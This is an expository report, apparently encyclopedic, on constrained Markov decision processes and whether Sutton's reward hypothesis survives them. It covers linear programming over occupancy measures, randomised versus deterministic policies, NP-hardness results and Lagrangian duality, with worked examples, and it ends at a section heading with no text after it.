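# Constrained Markov decision processes and the reward hypothesis

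## Markov decision processes, scalar reward and the reward hypothesis

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An agent acts in an environment that responds partly by chance, and each action brings a numerical reward. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward. The MDP is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error.

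In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward, a claim now called the reward hypothesis. The constrained MDP, in which an agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within set limits, is one standing challenge to it. Whether constrained problems refute the hypothesis depends on exact definitions and on what Sutton's loosely worded sentence means.

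### The model

An MDP runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes one of the actions available in that state, and the environment moves to a next state. The move may be random, so the model specifies transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. Each action in each state also yields a reward, a single real number that can be negative. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

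The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The modeller therefore has to include in the state any history that affects what happens next. For example, if a patient's response to a drug depends on yesterday's dose, then today's state has to include yesterday's dose. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest transition.

In a simple example, a workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn each morning. Running a good machine earns 10, and the next morning the machine is good or worn with equal probability. When the machine is worn, the owner can either run it, which earns 1 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which earns nothing that day but makes it good by the next morning.

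To complete the model, the owner must choose a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much tomorrow's earnings count relative to today's. It is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the distant future matters nearly as much as the present. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

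A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, which in the most general case includes the whole history so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, though it may still randomise. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The workshop has a choice only when the machine is worn, so it has two deterministic policies, which are to always repair the worn machine or never repair it.

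The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is its expected discounted return:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\, r(S_t, A_t) \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

Here $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r(S_t, A_t)$ is the reward for that action in that state, and the expectation averages over the possible sequences of states and actions when the agent follows $\pi$. Values are easy to compute recursively, because the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

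If $\gamma$ is one half in the workshop and the owner always repairs a worn machine, the value is 16 starting from a good machine and 8 starting from a worn one. The 8 is half of 16, because a repair earns nothing today and yields a good machine tomorrow. The 16 is today's 10 plus half of 12, the average of 16 and 8. If the owner never repairs, the two values are 14 and 2.

### One policy for every starting point

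Always repairing is better from both starting points, by 16 to 14 and by 8 to 2. In a larger MDP, one policy may do better than another from some states and worse from others. But every finite discounted MDP has at least one deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, even compared with policies that randomise or use the whole history. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, credit the existence of a deterministic optimal policy to work by Richard Bellman in 1957 and David Blackwell in 1962, among others. They note that dynamic programming, a family of methods built on the recursion above, can find such a policy.

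The reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári (2020) states in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the same deterministic policy is best for every probability distribution over starting states. This follows because the value from a random start is an average of the values from the individual states.

The workshop example suggests why randomising brings no gain. Suppose the machine is worn today, and from tomorrow on the owner will repair it whenever it is worn. Repairing today is then worth 8, and running the machine today is worth 1 plus half of 8, which is 5. An owner who tosses a coin to choose between the two gets, on average, something between 5 and 8. An average never exceeds the largest of the numbers in it, so tossing a coin can at best tie with the better action, and only if the two actions are equally good.

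Much of the later dispute depends on this fact, because it provides a test for any goal that someone wants to write as a reward. If a goal's best policies all involve randomising, or if the best way to act depends on where the agent is likely to start, then no single reward on the same states and actions has exactly those policies as its optimal policies. Any such reward would have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, which the goal rules out.

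### Sutton's sentence

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the hypothesis to a 2004 page on Sutton's website titled *The reward hypothesis*. Sutton repeated it in a 2018 textbook he co-wrote. According to the hypothesis, everything people mean by a goal or purpose "can be well thought of as" maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum" of one "received scalar signal", the reward. Conference slides by Bowling and colleagues credit the wording to both Sutton and Michael Littman, another reinforcement-learning researcher, as do Abel and Herrmann (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh.

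"Scalar" means a single number, so everything that matters to the goal has to go on one scale. "Cumulative sum" means rewards at different times are added together, with or without discounting. "Expected value" means only the average total matters, so a certain total of 5 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. Many tasks easily meet these requirements. A designer can give a robot −1 for each step it spends in a maze, or give a chess program 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

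The remaining words are harder to interpret. As Bowling and colleagues point out, a "received" signal could be one that the agent works out from its own observations, or one that an outside observer supplies. The goal is the agent's own in the first case and a designer's in the second, and the designer may see things that the agent does not. In most of this report's constrained problems, the goal belongs to a designer who wants a machine to do a job within limits.

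"Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase in the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues make it precise by treating a goal as a ranking of possible outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over histories of what the agent observes and does. A reward captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the goal does. This standard is demanding because the reward must get the whole order right, not just the top. A designer who only wants the agent to end up with a good policy might not need a reward that meets it.

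Abel and colleagues list the hypothesis among the "dogmas" of their field, but partly retract the word. They write that Sutton meant the hypothesis to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done in economics. They also compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies the informal idea of a computable function with what a Turing machine can compute. They ask researchers to keep using reward while staying open to other ways of describing goals, including constraints. SensorimotorAI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a March 2026 journal club where Abel presented the paper and the discussion covered reward and its origins.

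### Three ways to read it

Read literally, Sutton's sentence is a claim about what goals are, including human goals. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 conference session in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the hypothesis to motivation and morality. They distinguished reward from pleasure, since an athlete may endure painful training for a later achievement. One moral example was a person who picks up their litter, perhaps partly for the approval of others.

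Examples like these show that people can describe human conduct in terms of reward. They are weak evidence that human goals have this form, because any deterministic policy, however odd, can be described the same way. A reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes, and 0 for every other action, makes that policy optimal. Bowling and colleagues have a related worry that if behaviour defined the goal, intelligence would have little role beyond carrying out that behaviour. This is one reason they start from preferences over outcomes and state those preferences before saying anything about the environment.

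Szepesvári tests a narrower reading of the reward hypothesis that an engineer might adopt, in which a single reward function suffices for any problem people want an agent to solve. Many problems have several objectives. A government in an epidemic wants to limit the spread of a virus and keep the economy going, and a self-driving car's software must balance safety, efficiency and comfort. Szepesvári thinks it is close to a tautology that such problems are easiest to specify with more than one objective.

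A problem first stated with several rewards might still have an equivalent statement with one, so ease of specification does not settle whether a single reward is sufficient. The answer depends on what counts as equivalent. Szepesvári discusses a 2013 survey by Diederik Roijers and colleagues, who take the hypothesis to imply that one can replace a problem with several objectives by an MDP with a single reward and the same policies, which means the same states and actions. Szepesvári calls this "a rather specific interpretation". It is also strict, because a designer who could redefine the states would have more ways to find an equivalent MDP.

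Szepesvári favours another reading, which treats the hypothesis as advice that, given where the field stands, researchers will make the fastest progress by concentrating on problems with a single objective. Somebody can accept this advice and still admit that many real problems have several objectives. A counterexample to sufficiency therefore doesn't undermine the advice, but evidence that methods built for one reward are useless for several would. Szepesvári finds the hypothesis "limiting" for problems with constraints on value, but recommends, in moderation, that researchers give priority to understanding simpler problems.

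Constrained problems therefore bear most directly on the claim that one reward suffices. They bear on the claim about the nature of goals only if wanting a lot of one thing, within a limit on another, counts as a goal in the relevant sense, which is open to dispute.

### Expressing goals and producing intelligence

Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, later made a claim that sounds like the reward hypothesis but is different. In *Reward is enough* (2021), they proposed that maximising reward is enough by itself to produce most, and perhaps all, of the abilities associated with intelligence. The older approach explains each ability by its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception, or finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) for social intelligence. They argued instead that a single objective can explain many abilities,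 as when a squirrel needs perception, memory and other abilities to maximise its food.

Sutton's 2004 hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as a reward, while the 2021 claim is that pursuing a reward leads to intelligence. Neither entails the other. Every goal might be expressible as a reward even if agents that maximise reward never become good at much, and maximising some simple reward in a complicated world might lead to general intelligence even if no reward expresses certain goals. Bowling and colleagues explicitly separate the two claims and address only the earlier one. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, is among the critics of the later one, but a constrained problem that no reward could express would not refute the 2021 claim.

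The two are easy to confuse, partly because John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton gave nearly the same definition in an interview published by AIhub. Bowling and colleagues observe that anyone who accepts both McCarthy's definition and the reward hypothesis has a short argument that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. So researchers deciding what to work on have good reason to care whether the hypothesis is true of the goals people actually have.

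Many of those goals come with limits. Suppose the owner of the workshop, starting with a good machine, wants high earnings but will accept at most 0.2 expected repairs, discounted in the same way as the earnings. Always repairing a worn machine gives 0.4 repairs, which exceeds the limit. Never repairing meets the limit but lowers the value of the earnings from 16 to 14. The owner has set a limit on repairs but has not said what a repair is worth in earnings. Can a single scalar reward express a goal of getting more of one quantity while keeping another within a limit?

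## The constrained problem and its solution by linear programming, 1960 to 2000

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with budgets. Each action in each state still yields a reward $r$, and it now also incurs one or more costs, $c_1$ to $c_n$. Each cost has a budget, $B_1$ to $B_n$, which is the most of that cost the designer will accept in expectation. The designer also specifies a starting distribution $\mu$, the probability of beginning in each state. Let $V^{\pi}(r,\mu)$ be the expected discounted total of the reward under policy $\pi$ from that start, and $V^{\pi}(c_i,\mu)$ the expected discounted total of the $i$-th cost. The problem is then

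$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}(r,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}(c_i,\mu) \le B_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n.$$

The agent may use any policy, including one that randomises or depends on the whole history. A policy is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. A requirement to achieve a minimum amount of something good can also be written as a constraint, by counting that good as a negative cost and setting an upper limit on it. With no constraints, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

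The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) restates one of Altman's examples, a single-server queue. In each time slot, the controller chooses how fast to serve customers and how readily to admit new ones. It tries to keep delay low while staying within one limit on the cost of fast service and another on the cost of lost traffic. Without the limit on lost traffic, the controller could shorten the queue by admitting hardly anyone.

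### A robot that has to toss a coin

The smallest interesting CMDP has a single decision. A delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The cost might stand for complaints from pedestrians. The operator will accept an expected cost of at most 0.5 per delivery.

If the robot drives fast with probability $q$, its expected reward is $10q + 4(1-q) = 4 + 6q$ and its expected cost is $q$. The reward rises with $q$, so the operator wants $q$ as high as the budget allows, which is 0.5. The unique optimum is therefore to drive fast with probability 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 7. Of the two deterministic policies, always driving fast exceeds the budget, and always driving slowly earns only 4.

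The loss from ruling out coin tosses can be much larger than this. With a budget of 0.99, the robot would drive fast 99% of the time and earn 9.94, while the best feasible deterministic policy would still earn 4, the lowest reward available. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that restricting the agent to deterministic policies can reduce the reward by as much as the gap between the best policy and the worst.

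The budget limits the average cost over many deliveries. A robot that tosses a fair coin incurs a cost of 1 on about half of its deliveries and 0 on the rest. Keeping the cost below 0.5 on every delivery is a different problem, and its solution is to always drive slowly.

Because every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, no scalar reward on the same two actions has the coin flip as its only optimum. A reward that made the two actions equally good would make the coin flip optimal, but it would also make always driving fast optimal, and that breaks the budget. So no MDP with the same states and actions has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem.

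### From policies to frequencies

The robot's problem is easy to solve by inspection, but in a larger CMDP the agent has infinitely many policies to choose from, some of which depend on long histories in complicated ways. Linear programming avoids this difficulty. A linear program maximises a linear function of several unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve very large linear programs efficiently.

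*Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, 1960) showed how to write a sequential decision problem as a linear program, using an example from inventory control. The unknowns describe how often events occur. In a related discussion paper, Manne defines the unknown $x_{ij}$ as the joint probability of being in state $i$ and making decision $j$. In a handbook chapter on the method, Lasserre credits De Ghellinck and d'Epenoux as pioneers alongside Manne.

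For discounted problems, the matching quantity is the occupancy measure. For a policy $\pi$ and starting distribution $\mu$, it is

$$x^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr(S_t = s,\, A_t = a).$$

This is the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with early steps counting more than late ones. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1.

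The value of a policy is a linear function of its occupancy measure. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all states and actions, of $r(s,a)$ times the probability of that state and action at step $t$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$, adding over all steps and collecting the terms for each state-action pair gives

$$V^{\pi}(r,\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The same formula holds for each cost, with $c_i$ in place of $r$. So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward and the same expected costs, even if they choose actions differently.

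An occupancy measure can't be just any list of shares, because the agent has to get to a state before it can spend time there. It either starts in the state or arrives from another one (or from the same one, a step earlier). In symbols, every occupancy measure satisfies a balance equation for each state $s$:

$$\sum_{a} x(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') + (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s),$$

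where $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. The constrained problem then becomes a linear program in the unknowns $x(s,a)$:

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the balance equations and} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma) B_i \;\text{ for each } i.$$

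Each budget adds only one line to the program that would solve the unconstrained MDP.

The workshop from the previous section illustrates the method. The owner starts with a good machine, the discount factor is one half, and the budget is 0.2 expected discounted repairs. The unknowns are the shares of time spent running a good machine ($x_g$), running a worn one ($x_w$) and repairing ($x_p$). The balance equations are $x_g = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 x_g + \tfrac12 x_p$ for the good state and $x_w + x_p = \tfrac14 x_g + \tfrac12 x_w$ for the worn state, and the budget constraint is $x_p \le 0.1$. Repairs raise earnings, so the owner uses the whole budget. Setting $x_p = 0.1$ and solving the balance equations gives the last row of this table.

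| Policy | Running, good | Running, worn | Repairing | Discounted earnings | Discounted repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Always repair | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Constrained optimum | 11/15 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 15 | 0.2 |

Each entry in the last row is the average of the two entries above it, because the problem is linear and the budget lies halfway between the repairs of the two deterministic policies.

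### Why the agent needs no memory

The solution of the linear program is a list of shares, and the agent still needs a rule for acting. To get one, divide the share of each action in a state by the total share of that state:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{b} x(s,b)}.$$

The agent never reaches a state with a total share of zero, so any choice will do there. In the workshop, an agent following this rule repairs a worn machine with probability $\tfrac{1}{10} \div \left(\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) = \tfrac{3}{8}$.

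The rule is a stationary policy, and its occupancy measure is exactly the list of shares it came from. To prove this, write $x(s)$ for the total share of state $s$. By the definition of $\pi'$, each $x(s',a')$ equals $x(s')\,\pi'(a' \mid s')$, and the balance equations become

$$x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} x(s')\, P^{\pi'}(s \mid s'),$$

where $P^{\pi'}(s \mid s')$ is the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ in one step under $\pi'$. The true state shares of $\pi'$ satisfy the same equations. If there were two different solutions, their difference $d$ would satisfy $d(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} d(s')\,P^{\pi'}(s \mid s')$. Passing $d$ through the transition probabilities can't increase the sum of its absolute values, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks that sum, so $d$ must be zero. The state shares therefore agree, and so do the shares of each action within a state.

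The argument applies to any list that satisfies the balance equations, including the occupancy measure of a policy with a long memory. Some stationary policy therefore has the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected reward and costs. So an agent in a CMDP never needs to remember the past, although it may need to randomise. Derman (1962) had reached a similar conclusion for several control problems, showing that the optimal rules belong to a smaller class and that linear programming can find them.

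Policies with equal expected totals can behave very differently. The workshop's owner could toss a fair coin once, on the first day, to decide whether to always repair or never repair. This gives expected earnings of 15 and 0.2 expected repairs, the same as repairing with probability 3/8 each time the machine is worn. But an owner who tosses once may never repair, however long the machine stays worn, while an owner who randomises each time will eventually repair it if it stays worn for long enough. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) cites an example in which no mixture of deterministic stationary policies reproduces the probabilities that a randomising stationary policy gives to whole histories, even though some mixture always reproduces its occupancy measure.

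Stationary policies thus suffice for goals about expected discounted totals, but can fail for other goals. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) study goals of returning to certain states again and again, with constraints on probabilities. If a stationary policy gives an action some chance in a state that the agent keeps returning to, the agent will almost surely take that action infinitely often. No such policy can make this happen with probability one half, but an agent can do so by tossing a coin once at the start. Wagner and colleagues prove that every feasible problem of this kind has an optimal mixture of two randomising stationary policies. It also has an optimal mixture of two deterministic ones if the agent gets one extra bit of memory.

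### How much the agent needs to randomise

The robot has one constraint and randomises in one state. In general, an agent with $n$ constraints needs to randomise in at most $n$ states, however many states there are.

The balance equations and the requirement that shares be non-negative define a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. As Denardo and colleagues explain, its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so an MDP without constraints has an optimal deterministic policy. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a short note in the same 1960 journal issue as Manne's paper, used the properties of linear programs to prove that such a policy exists.

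A budget cuts the polytope with a plane, creating new corners where the plane crosses the old edges. For the robot, the polytope is a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast", and the budget cuts it at the midpoint, which represents the coin-flip policy.

Counting constraints gives the exact bound. A corner of a linear program has at most as many positive unknowns as constraints, not counting the requirement that the unknowns be non-negative. Here the count is one balance equation for each state the agent reaches, plus $n$ budgets. Each of these states needs at least one action with a positive share, which leaves at most $n$ positive shares for additional actions, so at most $n$ states can have more than one action in use. Szepesvári credits this result to Chapter 3 of Altman's book.

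Researchers first worked out much of this for long-run averages, which measure reward and cost per step over an unlimited future without discounting. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising average cost under linear constraints on how often each state and action occur together. Earlier solutions worked only if every deterministic stationary policy led the system into at most one set of states that it then never left, but this algorithm did not need that restriction. *Linear programming and finite Markovian control problems* (Kallenberg, 1983) covered the linear-programming approach at book length.

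Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied the case of a single constraint. They were interested in systems such as communication networks, which handle so many messages in so short a time that discounting hardly matters. Using Lagrange multipliers, they showed that, when some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, the optimum is either a deterministic policy or a mixture of two, in which the agent tosses a biased coin at each step to decide which to follow. In a note added in proof, they showed that the agent needs to randomise in at most one state. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended this bound to $K$ constraints for systems in which every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

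Beutler and Ross also warn against what they call a tempting error, assuming that blending two policies step by step blends their long-run frequencies in the same proportion. In a discounted version of the workshop example, the optimal totals lie exactly halfway between those of the two deterministic policies, but the optimal policy repairs a worn machine with probability 3/8. An owner who never repairs spends a third of the discounted time with a worn machine, while an owner who always repairs spends a fifth. In an equal mixture of the two, 5/8 of the worn-machine time therefore comes from the owner who never repairs.

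For discounted problems, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that the bound holds even with a countably infinite set of states, so the optimal stationary policy still needs at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. The bound doesn't limit how often the agent randomises, because a stationary policy that randomises in one state does so again at every return, possibly for ever. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore describe other optimal policies in which the number of constraints also limits the randomisation along any single history. Another option is to choose one of $n+1$ deterministic policies at random at the beginning and follow it from then on. Denardo and colleagues show that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

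### The best policy depends on the start

In an unconstrained MDP, one deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution. Szepesvári shows that this can fail under constraints, using an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay there, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent on the right can only stay, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The budget is 0, and the discount factor is also 0, so only the first step counts.

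Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability that the agent stays there if it does. The expected reward is $\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta)$, and the expected cost is $\beta(1-p) - (1-\beta)$. The cost is within the budget of 0 when

$$p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

The reward falls as $p$ rises, so the agent should stay left as rarely as the budget allows. If $\beta$ is at most 0.5, it can always move. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, the unique optimal probability of staying is $(2\beta-1)/\beta$. This is 1/3 when $\beta$ is 0.6, 2/3 when $\beta$ is 0.75, and 1 when the agent always starts on the left.

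The answer changes because the budget applies to the average over all starts. Starts on the right earn credits that offset moves from the left, so the more often the agent starts on the right, the more such moves the budget allows. The answer can change even if one policy is optimal from each state taken separately. An agent that certainly starts on the left has to stay there, and one that certainly starts on the right has no choice to make, so "always stay" is optimal in both cases. But if the agent starts on the left three times out of four, always staying earns 0.25, while the best feasible policy earns 0.5.

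Unlike a problem with a single reward on these states and actions, the constrained problem has no policy that is optimal for every start. A designer who solves a CMDP for one mix of starting states therefore has to solve it again if the mix changes, even if the reward, costs, budget and transition probabilities stay the same. For a related reason, an agent that solves its problem again partway through may arrive at a different plan.

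One way to avoid the dependence on averages is to require the cost to stay within budget from every starting state. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) studies this version of the problem, restricted to deterministic stationary policies. In Szepesvári's example, this requirement would force the agent always to stay on the left and give up all the reward it could have gained by using the credits.

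### The difficulty of finding a deterministic policy

Randomising is sometimes hard to defend in practice. Szepesvári mentions a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. A carefully controlled pseudorandom generator would make the results reproducible, but wouldn't help much with accountability or explanation. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, imagines a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A designer might well accept a lower reward in exchange for a deterministic policy.

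The best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints is much harder to find. Linear programming no longer helps, because its solution may lie between corners of the original polytope, and deterministic policies are found only at the corners. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With twenty states and two actions in each, there are already more than a million.

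Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, showed that the problem includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a special case, so it probably has no fast general solution. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. It is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows such a method.

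Szepesvári works through a version of the reduction. Each town becomes a state, and each road out of a town becomes an action that leads with certainty to the next town. A deterministic policy therefore picks one road out of every town. One town is home, and the agent starts there. Count 1 for every departure from home, and discount the count with $\gamma = 1/2$. If the agent first gets back home after $m$ steps, it will repeat the same loop for ever, and its total count is

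$$1 + 2^{-m} + 2^{-2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-m}}.$$

With four towns, the count is 4/3 for a loop of two steps, 8/7 for three steps and 16/15 for four. It is exactly 1 if the agent never returns. The count therefore determines the length of the loop.

If the count must be both at most 16/15 and at least 16/15, a deterministic policy that meets both constraints must return home after exactly four steps. It can't visit any other town twice on the way, because it would leave by the same road each time and circle without ever reaching home. The four steps must therefore visit all four towns. A feasible deterministic policy exists exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, so even checking whether one exists is NP-hard.

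The reduction fails if the agent may randomize. Suppose one policy returns home every two steps and another never returns. An agent that follows the first with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5 has an expected count of 16/15, even if the network has no Hamiltonian cycle. When randomization is allowed, linear programming can settle feasibility quickly.

Szepesvári notes that Filar and Krass had shown before Feinberg, in 1994, that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for a class of constrained problems with average rewards. Later researchers have also used the connection in the other direction, studying Hamiltonian cycles with MDPs. Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2020) embed the cycle problem in a discounted MDP and analyse the resulting polytope, where finding a Hamiltonian cycle reduces to finding corners of a particular kind.

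The reduction uses two constraints. With only one, feasibility is easy to check, because the designer can ignore the reward and minimise the cost as in an ordinary MDP. Some deterministic policy achieves the minimum, and if it exceeds the budget, no policy is feasible. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still NP-hard, but McMahan proved that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$, an algorithm can find a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and earns within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\epsilon$, as long as the rewards are not too large. McMahan says the question had been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's paper. His setting differs slightly because his problems last a fixed number of steps and his deterministic policies may depend on history.

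The algorithm reverses the problem by computing the lowest cost at which the agent can earn each possible level of reward. It then picks the highest level whose cost is within the budget. For the delivery robot, the lowest cost is 0 for any level up to 4 and 1 for any level above 4, up to 10. With a budget of 0.5, the algorithm picks 4.

When there are many steps, the algorithm adds a "value demand" to the state, which is the expected reward the agent still has to earn. At each step the agent picks an action and sets a new demand for every state that might come next. The immediate reward plus the average of the new demands must be at least the current demand. Working backwards from the last step gives the lowest-cost way to meet each demand.

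This computation could become impractically large for two reasons. First, there may be many ways to divide a demand among the possible next states, a problem similar to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items it can hold. McMahan handles this by setting the demands for one next state at a time. Second, there may be many distinct demands, so he reduces their number by rounding them down. A lower demand never costs more to meet, so rounding may lose a little reward but can't push the cost over the budget.

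The running time is polynomial, but it grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. The method also handles stricter limits, such as a cost that must stay within budget on every possible run. But it can't handle several of these constraints at once, and no general method is likely to, because finding even one feasible deterministic policy is then NP-hard. McMahan leaves open whether useful special cases with several constraints are easier.

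### Costs that fade at different rates

So far, the reward and the costs have shared one discount factor. A designer may want different ones, for example to count profits over years but noise only over days. Using different discount factors makes the problem hard even when the agent may randomise.

Each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, because it weights early and late steps differently. If the agent follows a single stationary policy, the measures must all imply the same action probabilities in every state. That condition equates ratios of unknowns, so it is not linear and cannot be a constraint in a linear program. Feinberg shows that finding an optimal stationary policy under constraints is NP-hard when the objectives combine different discount factors. In Szepesvári's version, checking feasibility is NP-hard with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints that have distinct discount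 factors.

When two quantities are discounted at different rates, their relative importance changes over time. The best action in a state can then depend on the time, so there may be no optimal stationary policy. Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, proved that if any feasible policy exists, there is an optimal one that eventually becomes deterministic and stationary. Before then, its choices may depend on the time as well as the state, and it may randomise, but the number of constraints limits the total number of actions that randomisation adds.

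## Lagrange multipliers and why a weighted sum of rewards falls short, 1985 to 2020

Solving a constrained problem by linear programming does not require specifying how much reward a unit of cost is worth. A more obvious approach is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the reward. Suppose the owner of the workshop counts each repair as a loss of 5 in earnings. Earnings and repairs are then on one scale, and any method for ordinary MDPs can find the best policy.

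Lagrange multipliers are weights used to subtract the constrained quantities from the reward, which leaves a single scalar to maximize. Beutler and Ross used them in 1985 to solve problems with one constraint. With the right multipliers, the maximum of this weighted sum, after a fixed adjustment, equals the best reward achievable under the constraints. This comes close to showing that scalar reward is enough, but some policies that maximize the weighted sum may violate the constraints.

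### Prices and bounds

Give each cost $c_i$ a multiplier $\lambda_i$, which is zero or positive. The Lagrangian of a policy $\pi$ is its expected reward plus a charge or credit for each budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^{\pi}(r,\mu) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i\left(B_i - V^{\pi}(c_i,\mu)\right).$$

The Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda_i$ from a policy's value for each unit by which the policy exceeds budget $i$, and adds $\lambda_i$ for each unit by which it stays under. Because expectations are additive, the Lagrangian equals the policy's value under the single reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, plus the constant $\sum_i \lambda_i B_i$. Maximising it for given multipliers is therefore an ordinary MDP problem. The constant is the same for every policy, so the budgets do not affect which policy is best for those multipliers.

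The dual function $d(\lambda)$ is the largest value of the Lagrangian at given multipliers:

$$d(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For any nonnegative multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. This is because a feasible policy stays within every budget, so its penalties are zero or negative, and subtracting them from its reward gives a Lagrangian at least as large as the reward. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. Strong duality holds if that bound equals the optimum of the constrained problem, and any difference between them is the duality gap.

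When strong duality holds, an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and optimal multipliers $\lambda^*$ form a saddle point. No other policy raises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, and no other multipliers lower it at $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ exceeded a budget, raising that budget's multiplier would lower the Lagrangian without limit, so $\pi^*$ must be feasible. It must also satisfy

$$\lambda_i^*\left(B_i - V^{\pi^*}(c_i,\mu)\right) = 0 \quad \text{for each } i.$$

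This condition is complementary slackness. If the optimal policy leaves some of a budget unspent, the price of that cost is zero.

Beutler and Ross also proved the converse. If a policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and its cost exactly equals the budget, then it is optimal for the constrained problem. The Lagrangian adds $\lambda$ times the unspent budget to the reward, so it is at least as large as the reward for any feasible policy, and equal to the reward for this one. Since this policy also maximises the Lagrangian, no feasible policy has a larger reward. The proof needs both conditions, but an agent that maximises a weighted reward is guaranteed to satisfy only the first.

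### Why the lowest bound is exact

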